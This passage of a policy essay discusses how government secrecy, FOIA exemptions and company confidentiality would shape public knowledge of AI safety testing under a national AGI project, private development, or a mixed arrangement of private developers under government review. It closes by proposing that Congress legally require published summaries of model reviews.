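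But several exceptions could cover AI, including those for information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, weaken American codes, or reveal advanced technology in a US weapon system. ACHRE also found that officials had paid too little attention to when a secret would stop being sensitive. It describes information that was "born secret" and often stayed that way. In its response to the committee, available from the Department of Energy, the Clinton administration said it had changed rules that kept documents secret for years longer than necessary.

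Aschenbrenner favors government control partly because he thinks courts, Congress and a professional military are better checks on a powerful technology than AI company boards, which he considers untested or already discredited. To avoid repeating the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, he would involve Congress and have the Senate confirm the AI project's leaders. This would let elected officials know what was happening, but a senator who learned about a dangerous test in a classified briefing could not simply tell voters.

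A government project would therefore be better for historians, and possibly for Congress, than a private industry that deletes its files, but it would probably be worse for someone who wants to know this year whether a new model is safe.

### Private developers under secret government review

The United States may not have to choose between fully private development and a national project. It already has a mixed arrangement, in which companies build the models and the government reviews some of them under terms it refuses to publish. Forethought expects the government to be heavily involved in AGI development with or without a national project, and mentions defense contracts and public-private partnerships as alternatives to a single project.

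When the government tests a company's model, both government and company secrecy could keep the results from the public. Suppose a test finds that a model can hack into power stations, and the company adds safeguards and releases it. The government would answer a FOIA request for the results by claiming that they are classified and contain company secrets. Someone who later sued the company could demand its copy of the results, but the government could claim the state secrets privilege. The company could still tell customers that its model had passed a federal review, even though they couldn't read the review.

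Officials may also know too little about AI systems that private companies own. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to check these systems. Deeks says government lawyers will find it harder to trace the data behind a system if a contractor trained it. If a national project employed its own researchers, they should at least be able to answer its lawyers' questions.

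But a company that remains independent can dispute the government's decisions in court. Anthropic's suit over its supply-chain designation made public how a military version of Claude worked and how the government justified punishing the company. If Anthropic's engineers had been federal employees, their disagreement with the Pentagon would probably have remained in internal emails, which the government could withhold as deliberative records.

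The mixed arrangement is therefore likely to reveal more when the government and the companies disagree than when they cooperate. A company that depends on the government for contracts, computing power or permission to release its models has less reason to start a public fight. The joint venture Aschenbrenner proposes would keep the companies privately owned but remove much of their independence, so it could be nearly as closed as a government agency and still fall largely outside FOIA.

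Forethought warns that transparency rules for a single project would be a matter of policy, and so easier to remove than competitive pressure. A voluntary review that the White House designed by itself has the same weakness. Congress could make disclosure harder to abandon by legally requiring the government to publish the legal basis for each review, its general procedures and an unclassified summary of the results. The law could cover both company and government models, and disclosure would not depend on someone being injured, a company refusing to settle or an energy secretary deciding to open the files.
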